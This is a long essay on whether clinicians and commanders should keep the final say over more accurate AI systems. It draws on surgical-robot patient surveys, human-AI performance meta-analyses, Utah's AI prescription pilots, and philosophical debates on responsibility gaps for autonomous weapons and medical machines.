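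Ficuciello and colleagues think that information about the surgeon's power to overrule the robot may be crucial to such a decision, especially when the robot is new and nobody has reliable statistics about it. They add that a surgeon who can't answer a patient's questions about the robot could bring in an engineer who can. Bringing in an engineer would hardly be possible when a patient arrives in an ambulance.

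What patients want matters most when someone arrives unconscious and has never discussed the subject. Doctors commonly treat such patients without consent when waiting would be dangerous, assuming they would agree. That assumption may not hold for this particular treatment.

Between April and July 2025, Wu, Varnado and colleagues interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at an American hospital (*Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, 2026). Of these patients, 56 per cent were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to be operated on by a semi-autonomous robot. The share fell to 43 per cent if the robot controlled the instruments (46 in the study's summary), and to 14 per cent if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled.

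All of them expected the surgeon to be in the room, even if the robot did the work. They were more willing to let a robot remove an appendix than operate on a brain, which is a problem for a robot meant to treat burst aneurysms, since many of these are in the brain. One woman worried about a glitch that "might make it too late for the surgeon to correct". A man whose own operation had been his surgeon's fifth or sixth of the day was more enthusiastic, because a robot doesn't get tired.

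Nearly all the patients wanted to know how the robot would be used, and about three quarters wanted to know how much autonomy it would have and how the surgeon would deal with a failure. A hospital that used an emergency robot without telling patients that the surgeon couldn't stop it would be withholding information that most of these patients would want.

The interviews don't quite show that most patients would refuse the emergency robot. The sample was small, from one hospital, and fewer than one in ten of the people the researchers contacted took part. The interviewers also began by describing several benefits of such robots, which may have made people more willing. More importantly, patients rated the robot's control over things like planning, instruments and changes of plan, but not in an emergency where waiting for the surgeon would itself be dangerous.

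Wu and colleagues report that patients wanted the surgeon's oversight because they thought the robot could make the operation riskier. A patient who wants a surgeon in control for this reason should change her mind if the surgeon's control turned out to be riskier. But some patients also valued the surgeon's empathy and the trust they had built with the surgeon, which better survival rates would not replace. An unconscious patient can't enjoy that relationship during the emergency, though she may still care that someone she could trust decided what to do.

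Hospitals could learn more by asking people directly, before an emergency. Using the invented figures for long delays, they could ask whether people want the surgeon to be able to stop the robot if 92 in 100 patients survive when the surgeon has that power and 96 in 100 survive when the surgeon does not.

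## Whether a clinician should keep the final say over a more accurate machine

Most medical decisions don't have to be made in seconds. A doctor who reads a scan or renews a prescription usually has time to consider a program's answer and overrule it. But the appeal to the patient's good that might justify giving up control in a surgical emergency could apply here too, because a clinician who overrules a more accurate machine will sometimes do so when it was right. The argument has five premises, of which the second and third are empirical and the fourth partly so:

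1. Clinicians should do what is best for their patients.
2. For some routine decisions, a machine working alone makes fewer mistakes than a clinician working alone.
3. It also makes fewer mistakes than a clinician who sees its answer and has the final say.
4. Patients are better off, by their own standards, when there are fewer of these mistakes.
5. Nothing else that the clinician's final say protects is worth the cost to patients.

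For these decisions, the clinician should therefore let the machine's answer stand.

The third premise doesn't follow from the second. Suppose a program is right about 90 of 100 scans, and a radiologist who is right about only 80 of them on her own overrules it 12 times. On a yes-or-no question,

final accuracy = machine's accuracy + share rightly overruled − share wrongly overruled.

If the radiologist is right in 8 of the 12 cases where she overrules the program, the total rises to 94, and if she is right in 4, it falls to 86. Her final say therefore helps only if she is right in more than half of those cases. A radiologist who is less accurate than the program overall could meet that condition if she knew which scans she was good at.

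### What happens when people can overrule a better machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from several fields, including medicine. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare scores on very different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference by the spread of the scores. The result is called Hedges' *g*. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

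People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly biased against people with AI, because chance partly determines which of the two does better alone in a given experiment.

The average also combines two opposite results. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Only the cases where the AI was better are relevant to the argument, and they support the third premise fairly directly, because a person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems.

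The table compares two tasks from one of these experiments with the study of 109 clinicians who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas. The last row is worked out from the counts that Wies and colleagues published.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |
| Identifying birds | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |
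| Diagnosing skin lesions | 66% right | 80% right | about 72% right |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In the skin study, the clinicians' final diagnosis differed from the AI's in about 320 of 1,508 cases, and the clinicians were right in 101 of those. If they had accepted the AI's answer every time, they would have made about 120 fewer mistakes.

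In these totals, every mistake counts the same, although missing a melanoma is usually much worse than removing a harmless mole. If the clinicians mostly overruled the AI to be cautious, their extra mistakes might have done patients little harm. So the study supports the third premise for accuracy but does not settle the fourth.

The pattern seems to have persisted since generative AI arrived. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 newer papers and again found that people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so its exact figures deserve less confidence than those from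 2024. But the two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

Neither analysis is limited to medicine, and many of the participants in the earlier one were students or people doing small paid tasks online. Doctors may be better at knowing when to overrule a machine, though there is little sign of this in the skin study. The results also varied widely between experiments, so a hospital can't rely on an average to predict what would happen with its own program and staff.

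### From test cases to patients' health

Most of this evidence concerns performance on set tasks. A program can diagnose more accurately without making anyone healthier, for example if the extra tumours it finds would never have caused harm. Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome*, noted that in the few cases where hospitals had built AI advice into their patient records, the advice had failed to improve clinically important outcomes.

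That doesn't refute the argument, because clinicians in those hospitals were free to ignore the advice. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues also cite estimates that clinicians ignore between 49 and 96 per cent of the medication warnings that interrupt their work. Someone who accepts the argument could say that the advice didn't help because clinicians had the final say. But many such warnings may be trivial, and dismissing a trivial warning does no harm. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to compare outcomes for patients whose treatment depended on the program alone with outcomes for patients whose clinician could overrule it.

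Giving clinicians the final say also takes up their time, which matters even if they never make the machine's answer worse. Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, held workshops with 31 people, including pathologists, software developers, lawyers and patient representatives. The participants discussed a test for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The patient swallows a sponge on a string, which collects up to four million cells on its way out, and a program helps pathologists find the important ones. One participant said "humans should not always stay in the loop", because an overloaded health service also loses people's trust.

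If pathologists stopped checking the easy samples, they could screen more people and spend longer on the hard samples. Most participants accepted leaving the easy samples to a program, but they wanted pathologists to keep overseeing the hardest cases, such as abnormal-looking cells. Some worried that junior pathologists would never learn to judge hard cases if a program took all the easy ones. A hospital could address this by having trainees read easy samples for practice, but that would use up some of the time saved.

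Dividing the work is different from giving everyone a veto. In most of the experiments from before 2024, the AI made a complete decision and then a person made the same decision. Only three gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The combined result of those three was positive, but could easily have been chance (*g* = 0.22). The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments might explain this. A hospital that finds its clinicians make a program's answers worse can therefore give them the part of the decision that they do better, instead of leaving them out altogether.

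### Where medicine already lets a program act

In a few areas, medicine has begun to work without a clinician deciding each case. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, give the example of programs that examine eye images for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. The program's output can serve as the final evidence on whether the patient has the disease. They call such cases the exception, since a program's output is usually one piece of evidence among many. The eye test suits a machine because it involves one narrow question, and the answer doesn't depend on what the patient values.

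Prescriptions are a harder case because they lead directly to treatment. In December 2025, Utah began a pilot in which a chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the pilot covered 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The chatbot checks the patient's prescription history, asks about their health and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the chatbot would then renew drugs of that class on its own.

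Removing the doctors has taken longer than these plans suggested. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to halt the program because the drugs can have side effects or interact with each other. None of the five AI specialists who oversaw the program was a doctor. Utah continued the program but dropped two drugs. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that in October a doctor still had to approve every renewal. In the early results it gives, the program recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. In the other cases the program asked for more information, such as a blood test, and the doctors thought this caution was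 justified 69 per cent of the time.

For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows.

| What the program advised | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 655 | 65 |
| Get more information first | 193 | 87 |

If Utah removed the doctors' review, then for every 1,000 requests the program would renew about 65 prescriptions that a doctor would have stopped or questioned. The 99.2 per cent agreement with doctors that Doctronic had reported to the state looks much better, but it came from the company's own review of 500 urgent care cases, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

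The program can also disagree with a doctor without making a mistake. The pathologists in the workshops distinguished an error, which falls below the expected standard, from a discrepancy, where two competent people differ. Some of the 65 renewals may have been discrepancies, and the figures don't show how often two doctors would disagree about the same requests. The figures could also understate the program's mistakes, since doctors who see its recommendation before they decide may agree too easily. None of the figures shows whether patients ended up healthier than they would have with ordinary renewals, so they can't yet support the second or third premise.

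Another objection is that a renewal can also give the clinician a chance to notice side effects. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash, the clinician considers whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's program asks about side effects, but it might miss what patients mention only in passing or what a doctor would notice without asking. This matters less if busy doctors already renew most prescriptions without seeing the patient, in which case the program's questions might even find more problems.

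A second Utah pilot goes further. Since October 2026, the company Nolla Health has used AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Adults with mild or moderate acne scan their faces with a phone, and the program chooses among eight creams and gels. Every prescription it writes carries a clinician's name. For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve each prescription before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 400, the program sends prescriptions without waiting for approval, and a doctor reviews them once a week. After that, a doctor will check at least a tenth of them once a month.

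A doctor who checks one in ten prescriptions will usually find common mistakes but often miss rare ones. Suppose the program issued 500 prescriptions a month and one in 200 was unsuitable. A doctor who checked 50 of them and recognised every mistake would have only about a one in five chance of finding any that month. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It would be harder to accept for a drug that can damage the kidneys before anyone notices.

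The systems that act alone, or soon may, have narrow tasks, and the acne program was allowed to start partly because its mistakes are likely to be mild. This is a sensible way to begin, but it limits what the pilots can show about high-stakes decisions, where a more accurate machine would save the most lives.

### Using a machine without deferring to it

Defenders of the clinician's final say can accept the experiments and still reject the conclusion. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that a tool's accuracy creates a duty "to use the tool, not to defer to it", because even a perfectly accurate machine does not determine what should be done for a particular patient. They say that safety rules like the EU's AI Act address whether a system is safe to operate, while meaningful human control concerns whether its use is appropriate for that patient.

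This is a good reply where values affect the choice, but it gives little guidance when the clinician's judgment and the machine's output conflict on a matter of fact. Suppose a program classifies a mole as a melanoma and the dermatologist thinks it is harmless. She has used the tool, since she considered its answer. If she is like the clinicians in the skin study and follows her own opinion, she will probably be wrong. A duty to use the tool seems to achieve very little if she can fulfil it and still do that.

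Asking the dermatologist for her reason is one way to give the duty more content. She may know something the program doesn't, such as that the patient injured the spot last week. Then overruling the program is reasonable even if it is better on average, because its record comes from cases where nobody had this information. If she only has a feeling that the mole looks harmless, the program's record is strong evidence against her judgment. Pozzi and colleagues would object that experienced clinicians have "tacit knowledge", a trained sense that they can't fully put into words. They may be right, and a hospital could test this by tracking the cases where a dermatologist acted on an unexplained feeling against the program. If her feelings were reliable, she would be right in most of them.

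Pozzi and colleagues criticise both the rule that clinicians should defer to AI and the rule that they should overrule it. Supporters of deference sometimes argue that a clinician who believes what the evidence supports will agree with a superior machine, but Pozzi and colleagues reply that research often overstates how accurate medical AI is in practice. Official guidelines to overrule AI "when necessary" are no help either, they think, because they don't specify when that is. A wrong override can also be dangerous. In 2015, five people were seriously injured on a British rollercoaster after someone overruled its computerised safety system. Pozzi and colleagues say that researchers have hardly studied whether similar accidents happen with medical AI.

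Pozzi and colleagues imagine a program that recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung. The doctor would rather watch and wait, because the patient is stable, has had bleeding in the stomach or gut before, and is afraid of bleeding again. They suggest that the disagreement could lead the doctor to a third option, a short course of blood thinners.

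The example shows that disagreement can be useful, but it doesn't test the argument for giving up the final say, because the imaginary program is only about as good as a doctor and medical guidelines leave the choice open. If the program were clearly better at predicting who would bleed and who would die of the clot, a compromise might be a worse treatment. A short course could carry some of the risk of bleeding while leaving some of the clot.

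Routine care allows another response that is seldom available in an emergency. When the dermatologist and the program disagree about the mole, she can have a sample examined under a microscope instead of deferring to the program or overruling it. Pozzi and colleagues point out that a second human opinion can take precious time and add a third view to the first two. But a few days rarely matter for a mole, and a laboratory test provides new evidence rather than another opinion on the same evidence. Testing would harm patients much less than a clinician's veto, although it would not help when the clinician and the program make the same mistake.

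Omeljančiuk and colleagues would resolve conflicts differently. They say an institutional or technical demand must give way if it threatens the clinician's ability to act as a moral agent towards the patient. This protects a doctor whose hospital punishes her for spending longer with a frightened patient. But it could also protect a doctor who keeps misjudging moles, since the rule doesn't depend on how patients fare. It needs an exception for factual questions where clinicians' overrides have a poor record.

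### Treatment and the patient's values

The argument's fourth premise assumes that a more accurate machine serves the patient's own aims. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, explains why it might not. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments for individual patients and marked each one green (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended). According to McDougall, the ranking was based on a single value, living as long as possible. Some patients prefer a shorter life with less sickness, so a treatment marked green could be wrong for them even if every prediction behind it was correct.

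It helps to separate two parts of the decision. In a simple model,

value of a treatment to a patient = sum of (probability of each outcome × how much that outcome matters to her).

A machine may become much better than any doctor at estimating the probability of each outcome, but the probabilities don't determine how much each outcome matters. If a program weighs outcomes the same way for everyone, it imposes somebody else's values on the patient, and more accurate probabilities won't correct this. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* calls this machine paternalism.

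McDougall argues that even if the program only gives advice, discussing the patient's values after she and her doctor have seen the list is too late, because her values then come in as a reaction to a ranking that already looks like the right answer. This seems plausible, since people who see one treatment in green may need some confidence to ask for another in amber. McDougall's remedy is to make such programs "value-flexible", so that they take the patient's aims into account before ranking treatments. This might also prompt a conversation about those aims, which busy doctors often skip.

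A patient's values and the medical facts can also be hard to separate. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* gives the example of Alice, who would accept the discomfort of chemotherapy if it let her live to see her granddaughter born. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy suits her. A program designed to extend life might still recommend comfort care, because it estimates that even chemotherapy won't give her enough time. That recommendation could be the right choice for Alice, but without an explanation, neither she nor Bob can tell whether it is right for her reasons. Bob therefore can't decide whether to defer to the program just from knowing what it was designed to achieve.

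Bob could learn more by asking the program for a forecast instead of a recommendation, and deferring to a forecast is much easier to defend than deferring to a choice of treatment. If the program estimated Alice's chance of living until the birth with and without chemotherapy, Bob would have good reason to rely on its figures, and Alice could decide whether the chance was worth the discomfort.

### Whose control the final say protects

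McDougall's point supports the patient's control, and the clinician's only where the clinician acts on the patient's behalf. A value-flexible program that ranked Alice's options by her stated preferences would meet McDougall's demand without giving Bob a veto. A doctor who overruled the program because he thought everyone should fight cancer to the end would violate that demand.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues connect the two kinds of control more closely, claiming that when the clinician loses autonomy, the patient loses it as well. This is true if a hospital makes clinicians follow a program's ranking, because nobody can then depart from it on the patient's behalf, but it is false if the patient can refuse the ranking herself. Their requirement that clinicians have authority over tools mainly protects the clinician.

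Doctors seldom defend having the final say by appealing to patients' interests. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues interviewed 24 doctors at Ghent University Hospital about imaginary programs that gave advice or blocked certain actions. Many wanted the doctor to keep final responsibility. Some simply wanted to stay in control, some thought a doctor must know what is going on, and others wanted to protect their professional autonomy. "I do not want [the system] to order me around," one said. The doctors almost never explicitly mentioned ethical principles such as beneficence and patient autonomy, though they may have taken these for granted. One gave a reason that would matter to a patient. A program might recommend the treatment with the best results in general, but the patient may do better with the one this doctor has practised most.

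Patients don't always get much control either. Legal and ethical experts in the workshops on the oesophagus test said that Britain's National Health Service doesn't generally let patients choose how a laboratory analyses their samples. They thought it might be unethical to offer such choices when money is short. Others replied that it might be unethical to leave people who distrust AI with no alternative. For a laboratory test the first view seems stronger, as long as the program is at least as accurate as the pathologist. The patient needs control over what happens to her once she has the result.

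Whether a patient needs a clinician to help her decide depends partly on how doctors are supposed to help. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes one model in which the doctor supplies the information and the patient supplies the values. A good program could take over much of the doctor's part. In two other models it describes, the doctor helps the patient work out her values or deliberates with her about them, and it is less clear that a program can do this. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports that the evidence so far doesn't support a general claim that AI improves the decisions doctors and patients make together. The studies it describes are too varied to combine into one estimate, so they don't show that AI makes these decisions worse either.

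The argument for clinicians giving up the final say is strongest for questions of fact with a clear answer, where someone has measured how often clinicians are right when they overrule the machine. In these cases, a clinician should overrule the machine only for a specific reason, or should order another test. The argument is weak for the choice of treatment, where a competent patient has the final say and the clinician's job is to make sure the patient can exercise it.

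Some patients will want their clinician to have the final say. A man with heart failure might hear that a program predicts the effects of his drugs better than his doctor does, and still ask her to decide, because he trusts her and is tired of making choices. If he understands that her decision may be worse for him, she has the final say because he gave it to her, but only over his own care.

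## Whether responsibility requires control at the moment of action

When a hospital lets an emergency robot work without an override, or lets a program's diagnosis stand, the people who chose the machine can answer for the result only if they can be responsible for what it does once nobody can intervene. One of the oldest arguments about autonomous machines implies that they can't be responsible in such cases.

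*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) explains that we usually blame an ordinary machine's failure on its designer, owner or operator, because they controlled how it worked. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that none of them chose. Andreas Matthias concluded in 2004 that people must either accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what these machines do, or go without them. Robert Sparrow argued that armies must go without them, since a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths.

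The argument for keeping control while a machine acts has three premises:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had control over what caused it.
2. Nobody has control over a machine while it acts with no one able to guide or stop it.
3. If a machine might do serious harm, people should use it only if someone would be responsible for that harm.

The first two premises imply that such a machine creates a responsibility gap. All three together imply that people should not use a machine that might do serious harm unless someone can guide or stop it while it acts.

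The first two premises seem to concern control at different times. The case of the drunk driver shows that people can be responsible for a crash they could no longer prevent, so the first premise is plausible only if earlier control counts. The second premise is obviously true only of control at the moment of action. A supporter of the argument therefore has to show that nobody had enough control beforehand either, and whether that is true depends on the machine.

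### Control through earlier decisions

Wood (2026) rejects the second premise, arguing that commanders can have enough control even over an off-the-loop weapon. He accepts that weapons should be under meaningful human control, but thinks requiring control over each attack amounts to a ban. Such a rule would forbid missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. It might also forbid weapons that scatter several warheads, since nobody can foresee the exact conditions in which each will land.

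Wood compares these weapons with a smart thermostat. Suppose he sets it in the morning to keep his office at a temperature that feels right to him, and he can't change it later. He is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill in the cold. The thermostat fails the tracking condition because it can't adjust for the colleague's health. But Wood thinks he controlled the temperature and forgot about his colleague. He seems right about who is to blame, whether or not we call this control.

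His main military example is a weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving. She can also choose what counts as a target, perhaps by requiring all the sensors to agree before the weapon fires, and she can switch off the vibration sensor where soft earth would make it useless. The weapon's design also limits the harm it can do. If it carries one grenade, it can't bring down a large building, and if it switches itself off after an hour, it should do no harm the next day.

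Wood uses Sean Welsh's terms *policy loop*, where people set the rules that a weapon follows, and *firing loop*, where the weapon carries them out. In Wood's view, people need to be in the policy loop but not the firing loop. If a commander sends the weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, each vehicle it hits is a result of her decision.

The same is true of a bulldozer that it hits by mistake, if she knew this could happen and accepted the risk. Wood compares her with a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier knows civilians might be inside and can't control where the fragments go, but nobody would say he has no control over the grenade.

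Wood calls a system *will-extending* if it carries out what its user has decided, and *will-offloading* if the user lets it decide for her. An officer who approves targets from a program's list may be offloading her will, because she sees the program's recommendation before she has formed a view of her own. On this account, even though the officer approves every strike, she can have less control than a commander who launches a weapon that can't be recalled. Wood acknowledges that good design and training can prevent such offloading. The distinction therefore seems to depend more on how people use a system than on what kind of system it is. A commander who hurriedly accepts the default settings of an off-the-loop weapon is also offloading her will.

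### Where earlier decisions are not enough

Wood narrows his conclusion in several ways. He assumes that the people who develop and use weapons are trying to obey the law, because no rule would restrain people who are not. He requires users to be competent. He also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and says that precautions will probably have to increase with the time and distance between launch and impact. He claims only that lack of control is not a sufficient reason to forbid off-the-loop weapons, not that they are good overall.

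The assumption of good faith matters because many commanders are neither scrupulous nor criminal, but tired, badly informed or under pressure to get results. Rules about control are largely for them. Excluding weapons that learn in the field also removes many of the machines that originally worried Matthias.

Wood's account of control is also not quite consistent. He says someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over it and is using that control criminally. If that is enough, practically anyone who launches a weapon has meaningful control over it, and the principle forbids almost nothing. But he also says a weapon is under meaningful control if its user knows it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and to limit the possible outcomes. This second standard is much better. Under it, a commander who launches a weapon she doesn't understand lacks meaningful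 control, although she is still to blame for launching it.

The second standard also shows that his argument is most open to objection when the weapon targets people. A tank can be identified by its weight and noise, and it will not change into something else within an hour. A soldier may surrender or be wounded a few seconds before the weapon reaches him, and no setting chosen in advance can determine whether he has. If the weapon looks for enemy fighters with image-recognition software that nobody fully understands, the commander can specify what it should look for and still be unable to predict whom it will select.

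Wood replies that unpredictability is not a lack of control. It may instead mean that using the weapon breaks the legal rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters. That may make the attack illegal, but it doesn't settle what the commander is responsible for. If she knew that one target in a thousand would be a mistake, she can be held responsible for taking that risk, as a gunner can for the risk that wind will carry a shell off course. If she had no way to estimate the risk, she can be held responsible only for attacking without knowing how large it was.

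So Wood's argument works well against the second premise when the weapon is predictable, targets objects and operates within narrow limits. It is much weaker for weapons that target people, or that roam for hours in places where civilians might arrive.

### Blaming people for what they could not control

Keeping a person at the controls does not ensure that the right person takes the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, whose 2019 paper Danaher discusses, warned that self-driving systems can create "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human user takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's owners, although users typically have no say in how the system is designed or run.

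The Uber crash in Arizona partly fits this description. Only the operator faced criminal charges, although investigators found that the company's weak safety culture had contributed to the crash. But the operator had a way to intervene, so part of the blame may have been fair. A clearer case would be a driver who gets the wheel back half a second before a collision.

Elish's warning supports the first premise, because the driver's lack of control makes this blame unfair. It also counts against a common use of the third premise. If people insist that somebody must be responsible for every harm, a company can satisfy them simply by putting an employee next to the machine. The same could happen in Wood's policy loop, where a commander might follow the manual carefully and still take the blame for a defect that the manufacturer knew about but left out of the manual.

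### Whether somebody has to be responsible

The third premise requires someone to be responsible, but a victim's family may want an explanation, someone to blame or money for the funeral. Danaher cites a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that treats the lack of each as a separate gap. The report adds two gaps that can arise before any harm occurs, one when nobody has a duty to prevent it and another when nobody tries to become the kind of person who takes responsibility for machines. An insurance fund could pay for the funeral even if no one had controlled the car. The third premise is therefore easiest to doubt if it requires someone to blame.

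Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher summarizes the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace what a machine did to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and we can't sensibly blame the machine either, then nobody is a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one, so there is still no gap.

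The second half of this dilemma depends partly on what "gap" means. If a gap is simply a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, Tigard has described one and denied that it matters. Perhaps we shouldn't look for a culprit in such cases, just as we don't after an earthquake. But nobody chooses an earthquake, whereas a hospital that replaces a doctor with a program chooses an arrangement in which nobody may be answerable. The third premise requires only that patients can reasonably object to that choice in advance, and they can, even if blaming someone afterwards would be unfair.

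Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that we could hold some machines responsible in some ways. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, reply that punishing someone sends a message to society only if both the offender and society can regard the act as the offender's own. A machine with no awareness of itself can't regard an act as its own. They would still allow authorities to suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous machine, but only to prevent more harm, not to punish it.

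The disagreement may be less about technology than it seems. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that it repeats an older dispute about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to feelings such as resentment. If a hospital's program causes a death, people who consider these feelings central to responsibility will care a great deal that the grieving family has nobody to resent, while people who think responsibility exists mainly to prevent harm will be satisfied if the hospital fixes the program.

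### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but thinks some are worth having. He has in mind tragic choices, in which a person must sacrifice one moral duty to fulfil another. For example, a doctor may have time to save an 80-year-old patient or a 50-year-old one, but not both. Danaher follows Bernard Williams, who compared such conflicts to conflicts of desire rather than conflicts of belief. A man who thinks he got married on a Friday gives up that belief when the calendar shows it was a Saturday. But if he spends the summer in Aruba instead of New York, he may go on wishing he had seen New York. In the same way, the doctor's duty to the patient she didn't save remains.

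People cope with these choices by denying that anything was lost, by choosing and living with the guilt, or by letting someone else choose. Letting someone else choose can just shift the distress to them. Social media companies, for instance, employ moderators to look at disturbing material so that users don't have to, and the moderators suffer for it. A machine could take over the choice without suffering. But Danaher thinks we lose this advantage if we then trace the choice back to a person and blame her, so to keep it we have to accept the responsibility gap.

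He limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable machines that deal with the moral trade-offs. He also worries that people who hand over too many hard choices will become worse at making them.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that people cannot get rid of responsibility by delegating. In Danaher's version of Di Nucci's example, hospital managers let a machine decide how to divide a budget between treatments. They would have been responsible if they had divided it themselves, so it is hard to see why using the machine should excuse them. Danaher replies with the case of two farmers who cannot agree how to share a field and go to an arbitrator. He argues that their decision can be blameless even if the arbitrator divides the field badly.

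This comparison is only partly convincing, because the farmers can ask the arbitrator to explain the division, and can complain if he took a bribe. When the hospital's machine divides the budget, nobody can be questioned or held to account in the same way. Danaher would accept this, since he thinks it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for how a tragic choice turns out. But then it is also unfair to blame the doctor who had to choose between two patients, and we could stop blaming her without buying a machine. Danaher hopes machines will help break the habit of blame. They might, but families could just as easily blame whoever installed the machine.

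Danaher's conclusion also conflicts with the lesson that seemed to follow from Kozlovski's work on choices that reasons do not settle. If such choices call for a personal commitment, people should make them, but Danaher thinks people should sometimes be spared them. Both could be right about different cases. A dying patient who chooses between less pain and a clearer mind gains something by making the choice her own. It is less obvious what a doctor gains by choosing which of two strangers will live, although the family of the one who dies may prefer to hear the doctor's reasons.

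Danaher's machine might not give any reasons for its choices. Some defenders of algorithms count it as an advantage that programming a tragic choice makes the trade-offs explicit and so harder to ignore, but this could add to the burden that Danaher wants machines to remove. He answers that designers could sometimes build the system so that nobody can see how it weighs the competing values. This is the least attractive part of his proposal, because the same opacity could hide a prejudice against old or disabled patients. He does want people to discuss openly, before they delegate a choice, whether it is really tragic and whether the benefits of delegating it outweigh the drawbacks. That discussion would leave some people answerable for the decision to use the machine.

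Mainz, Munch and Bjerring offer another reason to welcome responsibility gaps, arguing that it can be bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing even if they feel no distress about it. This gives us one reason to prefer automated decisions, especially where the risk of wrongdoing is high. Suppose a prejudiced official would wrongly refuse a prisoner parole, and a program would make the same mistake without anyone being at fault. The prisoner is equally badly off either way, but if the program decides, nobody becomes a wrongdoer.

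They claim only that this is a *pro tanto* reason, one that has some weight but can be outweighed. In most cases it probably counts for very little. The prisoner would lose the chance to confront the official or receive an apology, and he may care about that more than anyone cares about the official's moral record. The people who installed the program could also have done wrong if they knew it was likely to make such mistakes, in which case there is no responsibility gap to welcome.

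Neither argument refutes the third premise for ordinary cases. Danaher's applies only to tragic choices, and Mainz and colleagues give a reason that stronger reasons will often outweigh. But both arguments show that "someone must always be responsible" is too strong as a general rule.

### Lack of control as the real problem

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, would drop responsibility from the argument. They say that the concept of a responsibility gap is incoherent and distracts from control gaps. A control gap exists when an agent has causal control over what happens without the matching moral control that it ought to have, or at least imitate. Suppose a program decides which patients get an early appointment. It has a great deal of causal control because its output determines who waits. If it cannot respond to the fact that one of them will go blind by Friday, it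 lacks the moral control that should go with its causal control.

This avoids the dispute over blame. The patient who may go blind already has grounds to complain about the program, before anyone knows whether there will be harm or who would be responsible for it. In a later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp takes a milder view of the concept of a responsibility gap and proposes splitting it into two more precise concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

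The idea of a control gap supports meaningful human control only as one remedy among several. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close such a gap: making artificial agents into moral agents, providing meaningful human control, safety engineering and social control. If engineers could make the program reliably put urgent patients first, that might close the gap with nobody supervising it. Anyone who wants human control to be a requirement still has to show that the other remedies are not enough, and the obvious argument is that a person must be responsible.

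### The duty to make sure there is control

Matthias starts with control and asks whether there can be responsibility without it. Hille and colleagues also found the reverse view in the health literature, that clinicians are responsible for ensuring control. They think that others probably share this duty, and that fulfilling it can excuse a clinician if something still goes wrong.

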